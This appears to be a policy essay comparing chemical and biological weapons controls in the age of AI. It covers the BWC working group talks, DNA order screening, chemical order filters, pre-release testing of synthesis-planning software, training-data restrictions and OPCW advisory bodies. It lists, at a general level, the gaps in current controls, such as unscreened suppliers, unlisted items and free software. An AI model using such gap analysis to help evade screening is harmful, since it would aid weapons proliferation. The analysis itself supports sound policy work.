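When the BWC Working Group met in August 2026, its chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, pointed to recent reports of AI-designed viruses that do not exist in nature. By the end of the week, delegates had formally or informally agreed to 93.5 per cent of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because it measures the amount of text and negotiators usually leave the hardest passages until last. None of the agreed passages counts unless the group adopts the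 whole report by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States alone blocked a compromise on geography and gender in the choice of experts.

The proposed science body resembles the one the academies simulated. A Review Group would report to member states every year, and a smaller Reporting Committee would consist of experts acting as individuals. Working groups could study particular subjects for a fixed time. CBW Events reported that in February 2026 delegates agreed to fund the committee's experts from states' mandatory contributions. The working groups could also receive voluntary contributions, as the OPCW's group on AI did.

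The negotiators' last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded them that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

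A dispute over transfer controls could block the science body, even though it has little to do with science, because both are part of the same package. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists these controls among the most contested issues. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons.

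Even if the negotiations succeeded completely, biology would remain far behind chemistry. States could set up the science body at their Review Conference in 2027, but the draft provides only for further talks on verification. In August, delegates were still arguing about whether those talks could consider legally binding measures. According to CBW Events, some individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

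### How companies screen DNA orders

DNA screening is appealing partly because it doesn't need a treaty. A laboratory usually orders long pieces of DNA from a company, which builds them from sequences the laboratory submits. A careful company first checks who the customer is, then uses software to compare the order with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a biologist at the company examines it and may ask the customer about the project, refuse the order or inform the authorities.

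A long match is good evidence of what the DNA is. DNA has four letters, so two random stretches of 200 letters would be identical about once in 10<sup>120</sup> comparisons. The ordered DNA may still be harmless, because a harmless bacterium can share genes for basic upkeep with a deadly relative. The biologist has to judge whether the ordered gene is involved in causing disease.

Many companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. Some governments have since made screening a condition of public research funding or started to write it into law. But a company can stop only its own customers, and its databases contain only sequences that somebody has recognised as dangerous. Screening also does not affect people who obtain a natural sample of a pathogen. The participants in Trieste mentioned only in passing that AI could help with DNA screening.

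### Why a chemical order reveals less

An order for a chemical is as exact as an order for DNA, but it is usually for an ingredient rather than the finished product, and the same ingredient may go into pesticides, dyes and plastics. A few large companies make much of the world's synthetic DNA, whereas thousands of dealers sell industrial chemicals, often through other dealers. Asking all these dealers to screen every order as a DNA company does would be expensive and would mostly delay honest customers.

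Chemistry also has less need for such a system, because governments already control the ingredients they worry about most, whereas DNA sales have no comparable set of controls. The Convention prohibits exports of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the treaty, except for some dilute Schedule 2 mixtures, and requires a certificate that buyers in those states will use Schedule 3 chemicals peacefully. The Australia Group's members also license exports of precursors, and states declare their trade in scheduled chemicals to the OPCW.

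The nearest chemical equivalent to a DNA order is a request in which the customer names the finished molecule to planning software, a cloud laboratory or a company that makes chemicals to order. The provider could compare the requested structure with the Schedules and with close relatives of known agents. The OPCW report mentions such filters and says that outreach could encourage cloud laboratories to check their users, learn the relevant control lists and set up procedures for spotting suspicious experiments.

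Such a filter would probably raise more false alarms than DNA screening does. A nerve agent has only a few dozen atoms, while a gene has hundreds or thousands of letters, which means that many more harmless chemicals closely resemble a dangerous one. Many pesticides belong to the same chemical family as the main nerve agents. An imprecise filter would annoy pesticide and drug developers, the customers that software vendors most want to keep.

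### The controls side by side

| Field | Point of control | Who acts | Legal force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | DNA orders | DNA companies | Varies by country, often voluntary | Companies that do not screen |
| Biology | AI models before release | Developers and outside testers | Mostly voluntary for specialised tools | Developers that do not test |
| Biology | Sensitive data | Researchers, databases and journals | Mostly voluntary | Data that are already public |
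| Both | Exports of listed materials and equipment | Exporters, licensing offices and customs | Binding where national law requires a licence | Items on no list |
| Chemistry | Declared plants and trade | States and OPCW inspectors | Binding under the Convention | Undeclared sites and unscheduled chemicals |
| Chemistry | Planning software and cloud laboratories | Vendors, with encouragement from the OPCW | Mostly voluntary | Free programs and unchecked users |
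| Chemistry | Signs of AI misuse | National authorities | No duty on companies to report them | Authorities rarely see the records |

Chemistry's binding controls cover materials and sites, but its proposed controls on AI are voluntary, like those in biology. The binding controls therefore make it harder in chemistry than in biology for someone who already has a design to get the ingredients, but chemistry has no clear advantage in stopping people from getting the design.

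### Testing chemical tools before release

Of the biological measures, testing before release could be applied to chemistry most easily. Pannu and colleagues proposed it with pandemics in mind, so a chemical version would need to test for a different danger, such as significant help in planning or producing a highly toxic chemical.

Once a company has finished a new synthesis-planning program, testers could choose harmless compounds that are about as difficult to make as the chemicals of concern. Chemists would try to plan each synthesis with the new program, with the best free program and with no program. Specialists would then mark the plans without knowing which program, if any, had been used. If the new program helped much more than the free one, the company could restrict some functions or check users before giving them access. If it helped no more, restricting it would achieve little,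 because anyone refused could use the free one.

The OPCW could help to choose the stand-in compounds and mark the answers, since its staff know which steps are hard in practice. They could do this without revealing why one compound was a better stand-in than another. The cost would be manageable for a large company but heavy for a university team that gives its software away. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, but this requirement would not normally cover a small program for planning syntheses.

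### Limits on data

Biologists have also proposed keeping the most dangerous data out of training sets. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA. The participants in Trieste heard arguments that open data let other scientists check whether a model rests on sound evidence, and that closed data are harder to misuse or tamper with.

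Controls on data suit biology better than most of chemistry. Nobody has yet measured what many changes to a virus would do, so biologists could agree on who may see such results before they exist. Chemists have published toxicity measurements for decades, and nobody can withdraw all the copies. The newest nerve agents are an exception, since little about them is public. The OPCW's own research projects could create some of the missing data, so the OPCW could start by deciding who may see its own results before it produces them.

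### What biology could take from the OPCW

A standing scientific board would be the most useful chemical weapons institution to copy for biology. It would cost little compared with an inspectorate and would not require anyone to enter a laboratory. Some delegations in Geneva consist of one person, who cannot follow several meetings at once, let alone the literature on AI and virus design. A yearly summary from independent scientists would help those delegations most.

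The OPCW's arrangement would not carry over unchanged to the biological treaty, however. The OPCW's Director-General appoints the Board and can set up temporary groups without a vote. Nobody has that authority under the biological treaty, so its members have to negotiate who chooses the experts and when they report. As of August, they had also not decided what role consensus should play in the new bodies. If every finding needed consensus, one expert under pressure from a government could keep a finding it disliked out of a report.

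Lists of warning signs would be easy to adopt in biology, but biologists would have the same trouble interpreting them as chemists do. Prior describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had blocked several apparent attempts to use its Claude model for research related to biological weapons. The attempts included grant applications for "gain-of-function" work, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that such research can also serve medicine. As in chemistry, the authorities depend on the company to report such requests.

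### Why did the OPCW's advisers ask for less?

Biosecurity experts often want companies to accept specific checks, while the OPCW's working group mainly advised the OPCW to watch companies and talk to them. A sceptic would say that an organisation serving 193 governments, many of which want more AI, will inevitably avoid advice that offends any of them. The group's report partly supports this view, because its recommendation on software vendors is weaker than the measures described in its findings.

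But 15 experts had to reach consensus, not 193 governments. The comparison is also slightly unfair because it sets an official chemical report against proposals from academics and non-profits, who don't need any government's approval. Outsiders in chemistry, such as Onzila Aziz, have also asked for more. The members of the biological treaty, where a single delegation can block a decision, have adopted no rules on AI.

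The other explanation is that the OPCW can ask for less because it already has rules to rely on. This accounts well for the seven recommendations about the OPCW's own use of AI, since there are no biological inspectors who could receive similar advice. It does not fit what the group wrote about misuse. The group never argued that existing controls made new ones unnecessary, and it warned that monitoring purchases might give incomplete information and that people might find ways around the Schedules.

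The OPCW's limited mandate probably explains more than either, because the working group mostly recommended things that the OPCW could do itself. Yet Recommendation 16 directly asks member states to form partnerships on AI. The group could also have asked them to require checks by software vendors, using their existing duty under Article VI. The mandate does not explain that omission, but the wish for wording that everybody could accept may well explain it.
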